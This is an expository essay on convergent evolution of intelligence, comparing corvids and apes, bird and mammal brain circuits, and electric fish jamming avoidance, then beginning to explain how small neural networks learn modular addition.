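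Domestic cats also do as well as the apes when the tube is large. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, tested eight cats on four versions of the task. The cats succeeded on 98.75 per cent of trials with a large glass cylinder, above bonobos and gorillas, and on 73.75 per cent with a small plastic one, below macaques, dogs and wolves. In a follow-up with a flat transparent barrier, they succeeded on 98.57 per cent of trials when the food lay nine centimetres behind it. When the food touched the barrier, they succeeded on 62.86 per cent with a short barrier and 47.14 per cent with a long one. The cats' self-control presumably did not change between conditions, so the score also depends on how well the equipment suits the animal's body. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* raises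 the same doubt about parrots, which will wait unusually long for a larger reward.

Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted a set of tests designed for primates and gave it to eight hand-raised ravens at the ages of 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, though one bird dropped out during the second round. In one task a raven had to follow food hidden under a cup as the cups changed places, and in another it had to choose the larger of two amounts. The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans at judging quantities and at tasks meant to test whether they understood others' intentions. They did slightly worse on causal reasoning and communication, and clearly worse on spatial tasks.

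The ravens' poor spatial scores are surprising because ravens hide food and find it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the human experimenter as a competitor for the food. In a version of the same battery, four parrot species had done no better than chance on any of the physical or social tasks, even though other researchers have reported remarkable abilities in parrots. The parrots had worked with many experimenters, none of whom had raised them by hand, whereas the ravens were tested by the people who had raised them. A low score on such a battery may therefore reflect the animal's relationship with people as much as its reasoning.

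The scores don't establish Kabadayi and colleagues' conclusion that corvids and apes share "similar fundamental cognitive mechanisms". The cylinder task is scored only on whether the animal touches the front of the tube first, so an animal can pass because it suppresses an impulse to grab, because it has learned how transparent walls behave, or because its usual way of approaching food takes it round the side. All the corvids had met transparent surfaces before, and some of their few failures looked more like exploring the tube than a failed grab. To find out how an animal solves the task, researchers have to examine its errors in more detail or record its brain activity. None of these tests show what the animals want, such as whether a bird would give food to another bird.

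### Recording from crows during the memory task

In *Working memory capacity of crows and monkeys arises from similar neuronal computations*, Hahn, Balakhonov and colleagues (2021) recorded 362 neurons in two crows performing the coloured-squares task. The neurons were in the nidopallium caudolaterale, an area towards the back of the bird's forebrain that receives signals from all the senses and sends signals to areas that prepare movement. Neuroscientists therefore treat it as the functional equivalent of the mammalian prefrontal cortex.

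Many of the neurons fired at different rates for different colours, so their activity carried information about which colour the bird had seen. That information fell by roughly half when a second square appeared on the same side of the screen, and fell slightly further with a third. Squares on the other side had no effect. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys had shown the same pattern.

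Hahn and colleagues attribute the loss to divisive normalisation, in which the combined activity of a neuron's neighbours scales down its response. In the simplest case, a neuron's response to two squares is the average of its responses to each alone. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second for a red square in one place and 10 times for a blue one, and a second square, shown alone elsewhere, makes it fire 10 times. When both squares are on the screen, the neuron fires 15 times a second if the first is red and 10 times if it is blue. The difference between red and blue has shrunk from 10 to 5, so the colour is harder to tell from the firing rate.

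The researchers tested this account by comparing each neuron's response to two squares together (B) with its responses to the first square alone (R) and the second alone (P). If B is the average of R and P, then B − R = ½(P − R), so plotting B − R against P − R for many neurons should give a line with a slope of 0.5. Among neurons that carried colour information for a single square, the slope was 0.47 while the squares were visible and 0.50 during the delay.

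Other neurons carried information about colour only when there were two squares, and the slope was much lower for these neurons. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the crow was attending to one square more than the other, which would weight the two squares unequally. They did not control the birds' attention, so this part of the explanation is still a hypothesis.

The recordings are much stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than the scores, because the same limit on memory comes with the same kind of interference between items in both animals. But normalisation also occurs in the sensory systems of animals as distant as fruit flies, so crows and monkeys may not have evolved it separately for working memory. Each lineage may have put an old and very common computation to a new use. The match also covers only one part of the process. Rhythmic electrical activity appears to help information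 enter working memory in monkeys, but nobody had studied this in crows when Hahn and colleagues wrote. The evidence does not show a complete shared algorithm like the one found in two unrelated groups of electric fish.

### Layers, clusters and a circuit with three stations

The crow's prefrontal-like area and the monkey's prefrontal cortex both belong to the pallium, a region of the forebrain that all vertebrates have. In mammals most of the pallium is neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers, while in birds the neurons form clusters with no obvious layering. This difference led early twentieth-century anatomists to believe that much of what birds do is reflex, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*.

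In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the connections in the brains of pigeons and other birds and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. Most of his evidence came from the dorsal ventricular ridge, a large mass of clusters of neurons inside the bird's pallium. In this circuit, input neurons receive sensory signals relayed by the thalamus and pass them to integrator neurons. These pass them to output neurons, which send the result out of the pallium. Birds have a second version of the circuit in the hyperpallium, a structure at the top of the forebrain.

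| Station | Mammalian neocortex | Bird's dorsal ventricular ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Layer 4 | Entopallium |
| Integrator | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium |
| Output | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium |

Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor. Some gene activity supports this. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* reports, for example, that zebra finch neurons that receive signals from the thalamus switch on the gene *Rorβ*, as layer 4 neurons do in mammals. A few decades after Karten, the anatomist Luis Puelles compared embryos and argued that the neocortex and the ridge must have evolved separately, because they grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium. Both men had good evidence, Karten from finished circuits and Puelles from how they develop.

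### How chicks, mice and geckos build the circuit

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, tried to settle whether the circuits are homologous by following their neurons through development. (Amniotes are mammals, birds and other reptiles.) They reasoned that neurons in homologous circuits should come from the same region of the embryo and form in much the same order. Two of the researchers had earlier found a closely matching order across several species in the cerebellum, a part of the brain whose circuitry seems to be conserved.

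The researchers first dated the neurons by injecting embryos with a chemical that marks cells forming at that moment, then later checking where the marked neurons had ended up. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the input neurons form first and the integrators at an intermediate stage. In the mouse neocortex, other neurons form before the input neurons, and the integrators form last. The ridge also grows from the lower, or ventral, part of the embryonic pallium, which in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and areas that process smell. The neocortex grows from the upper, or dorsal, part.

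The bird's hyperpallium is a better candidate for homology with the neocortex, because it too grows from the dorsal part. But the timing of neuron formation differed even more there. In a mouse, a neuron's role in the circuit is closely tied to when it forms, whereas in the chick's hyperpallium, neurons that formed at the same time settled in all three stations.

In the gecko, the ventral circuit develops like the bird's ridge, with input neurons first, while the dorsal circuit starts with output neurons, as the mouse's does. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues had only eight gecko embryos, too few for statistical tests. If the pattern holds up, the dorsal order could be an old one that mammals and geckos kept and birds lost, which would make inheritance more plausible than the comparison of chick and mouse alone suggests.

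The team next tested whether the neurons themselves were alike. They measured gene activity in individual early-forming neurons, 3,123 from chicks and 3,634 from mice, and used a computer to group them by similarity. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, fell into four groups, each containing cells from both species. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on and make up the three stations, fell into six groups, and in four of these more than 85 per cent of the cells came from a single species. Some chick neurons used individual genes typical of cortical cells, as the finch neurons with *Rorβ* do, but none used the full combination that identifies a cortical cell type.

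To locate these cells in the brain, the researchers mapped the activity of 84 genes across slices of three chick brains. They found early excitatory neurons in the input and output stations, among other places. Only one chick excitatory group had a clear counterpart in the mouse, and most of its cells were in the mesopallium, which the researchers place outside the basic three-station circuit.

Finally, they built a mathematical model to see how brains that develop so differently could end up with similar circuits. They simulated randomly connected networks that grew as neurons joined each region at the rates measured in mice and chicks. By the end of development, both networks showed similar spontaneous activity. When the researchers shuffled the timetables among the regions, a measure of how the network's connections were organised was generally lower than with the real timetable. They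 take this as a sign that similar functional demands shaped both circuits. The model shows that different timetables can lead to similar activity. It is weaker evidence that functional demands shaped the circuits, because both simulations used the same rules for random wiring, which built in some of the similarity.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately and converged on a similar function. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out homology, since the common ancestor might already have had the circuit, and natural selection might have preserved it while its development changed. They find this less likely, partly because nobody has confirmed such a circuit in fish or amphibians and because they know of no other homologous brain circuit whose development differs so much. Their conclusion depends heavily on the premise that homologous cells must develop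 in equivalent ways. Some biologists would instead call cells homologous if their gene activity matches, wherever they came from.

### The companion studies

Two other studies appeared with this one in *Science* in February 2025. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) compared cell types in the chicken pallium with those in mice and non-avian reptiles. They too found that birds share most inhibitory neuron types with the other animals. Excitatory types had diverged in most of the pallium but were conserved in the hippocampal region, which is important for memory. Similarities in memory between birds and mammals therefore come partly from shared ancestry.

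Zaremba and colleagues also found that bird neurons from different embryonic regions can mature into the same type of cell. A difference in embryonic origin between bird and mouse neurons therefore does not guarantee that the mature neurons differ. The case for divergence is convincing mainly because origin, timing and gene activity all support it.

In the third study, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues compared enhancers, stretches of DNA that control when and where genes are active. Quanta Magazine reports that they used deep learning and found that mice, chickens and humans share some of the enhancers that influence the development of the neocortex or the dorsal ventricular ridge. As with Pax6 and the eye, structures that evolved separately may rely on the same inherited DNA.

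Experts interviewed by Quanta disagreed about whether the results supported Karten or Puelles in their old argument. Maria Tosches, who studies vertebrate brain development, sided with Puelles. Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains and once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the results were closer to Karten's view. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the work on chicks, mice and geckos, said both were right. This makes sense if Karten was right about how similar the circuits are and Puelles about how they arose.

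The data don't fully support Quanta's headline. The three-station circuits process sensory information, and Hahn and colleagues point out that the areas responsible for working memory differ more between birds and mammals than the sensory areas do. The studies also used chicks and mice rather than crows and apes. Although they did not examine the machinery behind corvid intelligence, they make it more likely that this machinery evolved separately.

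### Features that may be hard to replace

If complex cognition does not require a layered cortex, something else must explain why crows and apes both have it. In 2024 Güntürkün and two colleagues proposed four features that evolved in both lineages and may be hard to replace. The first is a large number of neurons in the associative areas of the pallium, which combine information from different sources. According to Pika and colleagues, songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, which helps explain how a raven's small brain can support complex cognition. The second is an area that works like the prefrontal cortex. The third is a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, in the associative areas. The crow's prefrontal-like area does receive dopamine signals. The fourth is a flexible way of holding information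 in working memory through changing patterns of neural activity. Hahn's recordings are some of the best evidence for this in birds.

The listed features plausibly matter, but comparing two lineages cannot show that any of them is hard to replace. Balakhonov and Rose suggest that if crows and primates evolved a large working memory independently, there may be no other neural solution for higher cognition. But birds and mammals may have reached the same solution because both started with a pallium. A better test is whether animals that lack one of the features, or whose brains evolved from a different starting structure, can do the same things.

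Philosophers have used the same brains to argue about multiple realisability, which in its strong form holds that a mental capacity can have a nearly unlimited number of physical bases. Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2004 that physical and historical constraints leave only a handful. Mallatt and Feinberg illustrate his view with oil-well drill bits, which must rotate and be hard enough to cut rock. Engineers have found only two practical types. Brains face similar constraints. Connections between neurons use energy, and simulations suggest that brains use the least when neurons are divided into modules with many connections inside each module and few between them. This would favour modular brains in any lineage.

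In a later book, Shapiro and Thomas Polger went further and denied that most of the classic animal examples, including the differently expanded cerebrums of birds and mammals, are cases of multiple realisation. Mallatt and Feinberg accept the constraints but defend this example. The 2025 studies support their case by showing that the difference extends to the excitatory cells themselves, but they don't settle it. Someone who agrees with Polger and Shapiro could compare bird and mammal neurons to two bottle openers made of different metals, which work in the same way. Answering this objection would require showing that the different cells process signals differently, but the studies measured gene activity and development.

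The two sides may be closer than they seem. Birds and mammals use different excitatory cell types but share a broad circuit and at least one computation. Their abilities therefore have two physical bases at the level of cells but only one at the level of the circuit. Constraint can explain why there are so few circuits even if each can be built in more than one way.

### How independent are birds and mammals?

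Birds and mammals are far more independent of each other than two species of ape are, with more than 600 million years of separate evolution between them, counting both branches. But their common ancestor already had a pallium, a thalamus and the inhibitory neurons that both still use. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues note that the same inhibitory neurons occur in turtles, lizards, amphibians and even lampreys, which are jawless fish. The excitatory circuits therefore evolved separately inside a brain whose general plan was already fixed. Tosches told Quanta that there are few ways to generate an intelligent brain, "at least within vertebrates".

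Octopuses and arthropods are a harder test because, according to Mallatt and Feinberg, the ancestor they share with us had no brain. Octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and carry shells to use as shelter. They have no pallium, and therefore no three-station pallial circuit, so flexible problem-solving in general cannot require that circuit. The features that octopuses and arthropods share with vertebrates are much less specific. Mallatt and Feinberg list large numbers of neurons, modules arranged in hierarchies, big regions for memory, and neurons laid out as maps of the body or the surroundings. But they count an animal as conscious partly because it has such maps, so finding the maps in every animal they count as conscious cannot be a discovery about consciousness.

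Coombs and Trestman compare animals by their behaviour and bodies. They link complex brains in vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods to these pivotal traits: flexible limbs, fast movement, sharp and mobile eyes, a sense of rotation in three dimensions, and layered brain structures for vision. The layered structures work like a stack of grids. Each point on a grid corresponds to a direction in space, and circuits in each layer pick out features such as edges or movement. In one of the simplest of these circuits, first found in the horseshoe crab, neurons suppress their neighbours, which sharpens the contrast at an edge.

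Some commentators thought the choice of three complex lineages was biased towards animals like us, and one pointed out that even single cells can cooperate in complex ways. Coombs and Trestman reply that by complexity they mean the number of parts that work together, including distinct brain regions, not resemblance to humans. Others asked why vision should matter more than echolocation. They answer that complex eyes appeared more than 500 million years ago, long before any bat or whale used echoes, and that vision emerged from a survey that also covered other senses. This is a fair answer about history, but it doesn't show that a lineage without good eyes could never become intelligent.

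The evidence about cognition is the weakest part of their case. One of their indicators was an open-ended form of associative learning, and a commentator objected that there is not enough evidence for it in all three lineages. Coombs and Trestman concede that the category is too broad and that few researchers have tested learning in animals outside the three groups. Some of those animals may look simple only because nobody has studied them. Two other commentators said that a causal link between control of the body and complex thought has not been established. Even if the traits occur together, they may all result from an active, hunting way of life.

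The similarities become less detailed as the species compared become more distantly related. Crows and monkeys both have a measured limit on working memory and a computation that may produce it, whereas vertebrates and octopuses both have modules, memory regions and layered visual structures. Shared ancestry may explain part of this difference, and a lack of data may explain another part, since nobody has compared an octopus with a monkey as closely as Hahn and colleagues compared crows with monkeys. Finding the same limit in an octopus, on the same kind of task and for the same reason, would be much better evidence of a general constraint on working memory than any finding from a second vertebrate.

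## Two electric fish: the same algorithm in different brain regions

Crows and monkeys seem to share one step in how memory works, but for two kinds of river fish, researchers have compared most of a procedure, from the signal at the skin to the fish's choice. *Gymnarchus* lives in Africa and *Eigenmannia* in South America. Both produce a weak electric field, a few thousandths of a volt per centimetre, by discharging an electric organ 250 to 600 times a second. Nearby objects distort the field, and receptors all over the skin detect the distortion, so the fish can navigate and find food at night.

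When two fish with nearly equal frequencies meet, their fields add. The combined signal swells and fades a few times a second, and these slow changes mask the ones that objects cause. The fish with the lower frequency lowers it further, and the other raises its own. Biologists call this shift the jamming avoidance response. The signal then swells and fades faster, and the brain largely filters out such rapid, steady fluctuations. To shift the right way, each fish has to work out whether its neighbour's frequency is higher or lower than its own.

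### How separate are the two electric senses?

Lampreys, sharks and sturgeons can all sense weak electric fields, an old ability among vertebrates. The ancestors of the teleosts, the group that includes most living fish, probably lost it, and only two distantly related branches regained it. In *Comparable Ages for the Independent Origins of Electrogenesis*, Lavoué, Miya and colleagues (2012) dated these events by comparing complete mitochondrial genomes, including those of 27 species of African and South American electric fish. The last common ancestor of the two groups had no electric organ and lived more than 85 million years before either group arose. They estimated that in each group, electric organs appeared between 16 and 26 million years after the ability to sense fields.

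The two lineages did start from similar parts. Their electric organs develop from the precursors of muscle cells, and both lineages use the same duplicate copy of a sodium-channel gene in these organs. Their receptors for high-frequency signals come from similar precursors in the lateral line, the system with which fish sense movements of the water. As with Pax6 and the eye, new organs evolved partly from old materials. These similarities help explain why both fish can produce and detect electric signals, but they do little to explain why both analyse a neighbour's signal in the same way.

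### Why amplitude alone is not enough

Suppose a fish discharges at 300 hertz (cycles per second) and its neighbour at 302, and that the neighbour's signal reaches a patch of the fish's skin at a tenth of the strength of the fish's own. Let Δf be the neighbour's frequency minus the fish's own, here +2, and let a be the relative strength, here 0.1. If both signals are pure waves, the combined signal relative to the fish's own is

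1 + a·exp(i2πΔf·t)

where t is the time in seconds. The 1 stands for the fish's own wave. The other term works like an arrow of length 0.1 that turns twice a second and alternately adds to the fish's wave and subtracts from it. When a is small, this gives

amplitude ≈ 1 + a·cos(2πΔf·t)

phase ≈ a·sin(2πΔf·t)

Phase here is how far the combined wave runs ahead of the fish's own wave, with negative values meaning it runs behind. At 300 hertz, a phase of 0.1 radians is about 53 microseconds (millionths of a second). If the neighbour discharges at 298 hertz instead, Δf is −2. Changing the sign of an angle reverses the sign of its sine but leaves its cosine the same.

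| Time (milliseconds) | Amplitude, with either neighbour | Timing, neighbour at 302 Hz | Timing, neighbour at 298 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | unshifted | unshifted |
| 125 | 1.0 | 53 µs early | 53 µs late |
| 250 | 0.9 | unshifted | unshifted |
| 375 | 1.0 | 53 µs late | 53 µs early |
| 500 | 1.1 | unshifted | unshifted |

The fish can tell the two neighbours apart by the order in which the wave's amplitude and timing change. Amplitude alone would not distinguish them, and timing alone would help almost as little, because both neighbours make the wave swing early and late by the same amount and the fish has no independent record of when the cycle began. With the neighbour at 302 hertz, the wave runs early while its amplitude falls and late while its amplitude rises. With the neighbour at 298 hertz, the timing is reversed. On a graph with amplitude across and phase upwards, the signal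 traces a circle, anticlockwise for the higher-frequency neighbour and clockwise for the lower one. The fish should lower its own frequency in the first case and raise it in the second.

### Four shared rules and the experiments behind them

In the late 1970s, Walter Heiligenberg and his colleagues worked out the rules *Eigenmannia* uses to do this, and in 1993 Masashi Kawasaki published behavioural tests of the same rules in *Gymnarchus*. According to Kawasaki's *Comparative Analysis of the Jamming Avoidance Response* (1996), the two fish use an identical set of rules.

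Neither fish uses its own pacemaker, the cluster of nerve cells in the hindbrain that triggers each discharge, as a reference. This is surprising, since the pacemaker would be ideal for the purpose. To test this, the experimenters silenced the electric organ with curare, a drug that blocks the signals from nerves to muscles. The pacemaker kept running, so they could still see which way the fish shifted its frequency. They then supplied one artificial signal in place of the fish's own discharge and another in place of a neighbour's.

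Suppose the pacemaker runs at 300 hertz, the replacement signal at 310 and the false neighbour at 305. A fish that compared the neighbour with its pacemaker would treat the neighbour as higher and slow down, while a fish that compared only the signals at its skin would treat it as lower and speed up. Both species responded to the difference between the two outside signals, regardless of the pacemaker's frequency. Trial and error is also an unlikely explanation, because changing the pacemaker frequency did not change the artificial signal, so the fish could not find out whether the change had helped.

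Both fish combine amplitude with phase, as the worked example requires. For *Eigenmannia*, this was disputed for two decades. Under a rival theory, the fish used a lopsided pattern of swelling and fading caused by overtones in the natural discharge. But *Eigenmannia* still responded correctly when that discharge was replaced with a pure wave, which has no overtones, as Kramer (2001) recounts in *Signal Analysis in the Communication of a Weakly Electric Fish, Eigenmannia Virescens*. Takizawa, Rose and Kawasaki (1999), in *Resolving competing theories for control of the jamming avoidance response*, repeated the experiments that had supported the rival theory. They found that changes in amplitude alone can make the fish lower its frequency, which seemed enough to explain the earlier results. The fish needed differences in both amplitude and phase to move reliably above or below its resting frequency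 as the situation required.

Without the pacemaker as a reference, both species judge whether a wave is early or late by comparing one area of the body with another. This works because the fish's own field comes from inside its body and stimulates the skin fairly evenly, while a neighbour's field crosses the body from outside and affects some areas more than others. When experimenters removed the phase difference between areas, the jamming avoidance response disappeared.

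The comparison can give opposite answers depending on which area is the reference, and both fish solve this problem by pooling results from the whole body. Suppose the neighbour's signal at 302 hertz has a relative strength of 0.1 at area A and 0.02 at area B. The timing swings by 53 microseconds at A and 11 at B. As the amplitude falls, the wave at A is early relative to B, which correctly indicates that the neighbour's frequency is higher than the fish's own. But the wave at B is late relative to A, which wrongly indicates that the neighbour's frequency is lower. If the neighbour turns round, its signal may become relatively stronger at B than at A, so the fish cannot rely on one area.

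Kawasaki explains that the fish give more weight to the result from an area where the amplitude changes more. In a simplified version, the phase difference between A and B is 0.08 radians, so A contributes 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 towards the right answer and B contributes 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016 towards the wrong one. The net result, 0.0064, is the square of the difference between the two strengths, 0.1 and 0.02. A square is never negative, so the wrong area can't outweigh the right one, wherever the neighbour is. The result is zero only if the neighbour affects both areas equally, which leaves no phase difference to use. *The control of Eigenmannia's pacemaker by distributed evaluation of electroreceptive afferences* (Heiligenberg and Bastian, 1980) analysed how *Eigenmannia* controls its pacemaker through this kind of distributed system. Experiments on both species confirmed that the fish choose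 correctly whatever the orientation of the neighbour's field.

Kramer disputes part of this account for very weak signals. *Eigenmannia* can respond to a neighbour's signal a thousandth as strong as its own, the weakest it can detect. The receptors that register amplitude are about 30 times less sensitive than those that register timing, so Kramer argues that near this limit the fish must be able to respond using timing alone. But a brain that pools signals from many receptors can detect changes too small for any one of them to register reliably, which weakens the argument. Even if Kramer is right, the four rules could still describe how the fish handle stronger signals.

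### Where each brain compares timing

Both species have receptors that fire once per cycle of the electric signal, so the timing of their impulses indicates the signal's phase. In *Gymnarchus*, neurons in an inner layer of the hindbrain's electrosensory lobe receive these impulses by two paths, one direct and the other through giant cells whose long, branching fibres spread the signal to both sides of the lobe. These neurons respond to the difference in timing between body areas.

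*Eigenmannia* also has an electrosensory lobe, but it does not compare timing there. Cells in the lobe pass the impulses to the torus semicircularis, a layered part of the midbrain. In its sixth layer, small neurons receive timing signals both directly from the lobe and through giant cells with wide-branching fibres. The two fish have very similar circuits, even though the circuits lie in different parts of the brain and the giant cells belong to different structures. Kawasaki takes the difference in location as evidence that the two lineages evolved the function separately, since a circuit inherited from a common ancestor would more likely be in the same place.

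In 2005 Matsushita and Kawasaki, in *Neuronal Sensitivity to Microsecond Time Disparities in the Electrosensory System*, measured how small a time difference neurons in the hindbrain of *Gymnarchus* can detect. They placed each fish in a chamber with an electrically insulating partition just behind its front fins, so that they could stimulate the head and the trunk separately. Then they shifted the timing of the head signal back and forth while keeping the trunk signal steady. A typical neuron fired more when the head signal was early and less when it was late, or the reverse. It did not respond to the shifts if only one compartment received a signal, or if the timing shifted equally in both. Of 123 neurons, 60 per cent responded to a shift of 5 microseconds, and the most sensitive responded to half a microsecond.

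Researchers had found comparable sensitivity in *Eigenmannia* only at the last stage of sensory processing, in a region beyond the midbrain. The two fish therefore differ in where they achieve their precision as well as in where they first compare timing. Whether this makes their algorithms different depends on how detailed a description of the algorithm we use, since the four rules do not specify how much each stage contributes.

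At least one step takes place in the same brain region in both fish. Carlson and Kawasaki (2004) found in *Nonlinear response properties of combination-sensitive electrosensory neurons in the midbrain* that *Gymnarchus* combines amplitude and phase in the torus semicircularis, where many neurons respond selectively to either a higher-frequency or a lower-frequency neighbour. *Eigenmannia* has neurons of this kind in the same region. The best-documented difference in location is therefore in the step that compares timing.

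Measurements of whole brain regions also point to convergence. Schumacher, Carlson and Carr (2022), in *Convergent mosaic brain evolution*, compared the volumes of seven brain regions in 32 species of fish, using X-ray scans and published data. Their sample included African and South American electric fish, some catfish that had separately evolved weak discharges, and non-electric relatives of all three groups. In all three electric groups, the cerebellum was larger than overall brain size would predict. An enlarged hindbrain and torus semicircularis were also associated with producing electric discharges and with the type of receptor a fish has.

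These changes are small beside the effect of brain size. The main pattern, which closely followed total brain volume, accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between species. A second pattern, in which the cerebellum, hindbrain and torus grew relative to the other regions, accounted for about 5 per cent, most of the rest. The South American fish lack the exceptionally large brains of the African group, so an active electric sense does not require a brain that large. Volumes show which regions grew, but not what their circuits do. The hindbrain and torus could grow in both lineages even though the timing comparison evolved in the hindbrain in one and the midbrain in the other.

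### A relative that uses its own motor command

*Gnathonemus*, another African electric fish, belongs to the same family as *Gymnarchus* in Kawasaki's classification, but the two are not very closely related. Earlier genetic estimates listed by Lavoué and colleagues put the split between *Gymnarchus* and the rest of the group at 85 to 142 million years ago. *Gnathonemus* gives off separate pulses instead of a continuous wave. Whenever its brain commands a pulse, it also sends a copy of the command, called a corollary discharge, to the sensory areas. This lets the fish separate the effects of its own pulse from outside signals.

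*Gymnarchus* does not use this copy, although its pacemaker has a similar anatomy. It has a nerve pathway resembling the one that carries the copy in *Gnathonemus*, but the pathway leads only to cells that drive the electric organ, not to any sensory area. The two fish face different problems, so this is not a controlled comparison. *Gnathonemus* gives off pulses and can block its sensory input for an instant around each one, but *Gymnarchus* discharges continuously and would have to block its input all the time. *Gymnarchus* might still have evolved a way to use the pacemaker as a clock, but it uses the same method as a distant relative on another continent.

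*Gnathonemus* also has circuits that compare the timing of electric signals, apparently to recognise the species or sex of other fish. The comparisons seem to happen in the midbrain, as in *Eigenmannia*, rather than the hindbrain, as in *Gymnarchus*. Ancestry therefore doesn't reliably predict where this kind of processing happens. In a wider survey, *Time-Comparator Neural Circuits of Gymnotiform Electric Fishes*, Kawasaki (2023) likewise reports that near and distant relatives share many features of the timing system, but the position and appearance of the structures that compare times vary by species.

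### What made the same algorithm likely

The first of the four matching rules is that neither fish uses its pacemaker, and the other three follow almost automatically from it. When two pure waves overlap at a point on the skin, the fish can measure only the amplitude and timing of their sum. Without using its pacemaker, it has to combine those two measurements and find a timing reference somewhere on its own body. Because a comparison between two areas of skin is sometimes wrong, the fish also has to pool many comparisons. The first rule therefore needs explaining more than the other three.

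The most likely reason the two fish use the same algorithm is that both already had circuits for measuring amplitude and timing across the skin. A nearby object changes amplitude and timing by amounts that depend on its electrical properties, so a fish that locates objects electrically benefits from tracking them together. Kawasaki suggested in 1993 that the jamming avoidance response evolved from these older circuits in both lineages.

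Evidence from a third fish supports this for South America. *Sternopygus*, a relative of *Eigenmannia* that seems to have kept many ancestral traits, has no jamming avoidance response and hardly suffers from jamming. Researchers nevertheless trained it to tell higher frequencies from lower ones. The fish naturally follows the movements of the tube it hides in, and after researchers repeatedly paired a signal with a tube movement, it made that movement in response to the signal alone. *Sternopygus* also has neurons that distinguish neighbours with higher frequencies from those with lower ones, but stimulating the region that contains these neurons does not change the fish's discharge. It appears to have the sensory part of the algorithm without the connection to the pacemaker needed to produce a response. Nobody has found an equivalent case among African fish.

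Their shared vertebrate ancestry probably helped as well. Barn owls locate sounds with separate pathways for loudness and timing, and compare the timing at their two ears much as the fish compare timing at two areas of skin. The owl's circuits serve a different sense, but the circuits of all three animals evolved within the vertebrate brain. The electric senses of the two fish are highly independent, but the brains that process them are much less so, as with the circuits of birds and mammals. An invertebrate that solved the same problem by the same rules would be stronger evidence that the physics alone favours those rules.

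The comparison is also biased, because researchers discovered the rules in *Eigenmannia* and then tested *Gymnarchus* for them. This approach works well for finding shared rules, but less well for finding any further step that only *Gymnarchus* uses. Kawasaki's experiments could have refuted any of the four rules, so the match is real, but "identical" applies only to the features tested.

### From one reflex to a whole mind

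The philosopher Jerry Fodor used multiple realisability to argue that psychology can be a science independent of neuroscience. Keeley (2000), in *Shocking Lessons from Electric Fish*, accepts that jamming avoidance is multiply realised but rejects Fodor's conclusion. Research on these fish has moved constantly between behaviour and nerve cells. For instance, behavioural tests showed that the fish combine amplitude with phase, which gave researchers a reason to look for neurons that do so. A sceptic could also doubt that jamming avoidance is multiply realised, since a similar circuit in a different part of the brain may be no more a different realisation than a car engine at the back instead of the front. The fish differ in where they achieve their precision, which partly answers this objection.

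The two fish are strong evidence that an algorithm can evolve twice and run in different brain regions, but weak evidence about how often this happens in minds generally. The fish need a single yes-or-no answer, there are few physically possible ways to get it, and experimenters can replace all the signals involved. Solving an unfamiliar puzzle or judging what a rival intends can't be specified so briefly, and there may be many workable methods for each.

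Even this reflex is less uniform outside the laboratory tests. Kramer reports that adult male *Eigenmannia* show almost no jamming avoidance, that adult females usually shift in only one direction, and that only some juveniles behave as the standard account predicts. He also doubts that natural signals are often strong enough to interfere with locating objects, and proposes that the shift helps the fish examine a neighbour's waveform, which differs between the sexes. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* reports the surprising finding that wild *Eigenmannia* kept small differences in frequency for long periods, although such differences trigger the response in restrained laboratory fish.

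The algorithm therefore does not always produce the same behaviour, and fish can use it for different purposes. *Sternopygus*, which does not avoid jamming, may use its ability to tell higher frequencies from lower ones in courtship and in contests over rank. A biologist who knew only how these fish compare frequencies could not tell whether a particular fish was avoiding interference, looking for a mate or assessing a rival.

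## Small neural networks that learn clock arithmetic

Researchers can train a small neural network hundreds of times from different random starting numbers and inspect every number inside each one, whereas they can't rerun the evolution of an electric sense. They often train these networks on modular addition, in which numbers go around in a circle, as on a clock face. Eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), where 12 is the modulus, or the size of the circle.

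Each sum has one right answer, so networks that get every sum right have the same capability on this task and can differ only in their representations, algorithms or implementation. These networks also come close to providing the needed test of Minsky's claim about arithmetic, because they are trained only on sums and answers.

These networks are not very independent, since they learn the same sums by much the same training procedure, so differences between them are more surprising than similarities. Many researchers expected similarities because of the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar circuits, meaning groups of connected parts that do a recognisable job. If this is true, a researcher who worked out how one network works would understand many others.

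### Adding angles: the clock

A network first converts each input number into a list of numbers called an embedding, which works like a set of coordinates. Training on modular addition often arranges these embeddings in circles. With a modulus of 12, neighbouring numbers can sit 30° apart, which puts 8 at 240° and 6 at 180°. To compute 8 + 6, the clock method adds the angles to get 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

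The network works with coordinates instead of angles, so it needs two formulas from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. The network then scores every possible answer by how close it lies to that point. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

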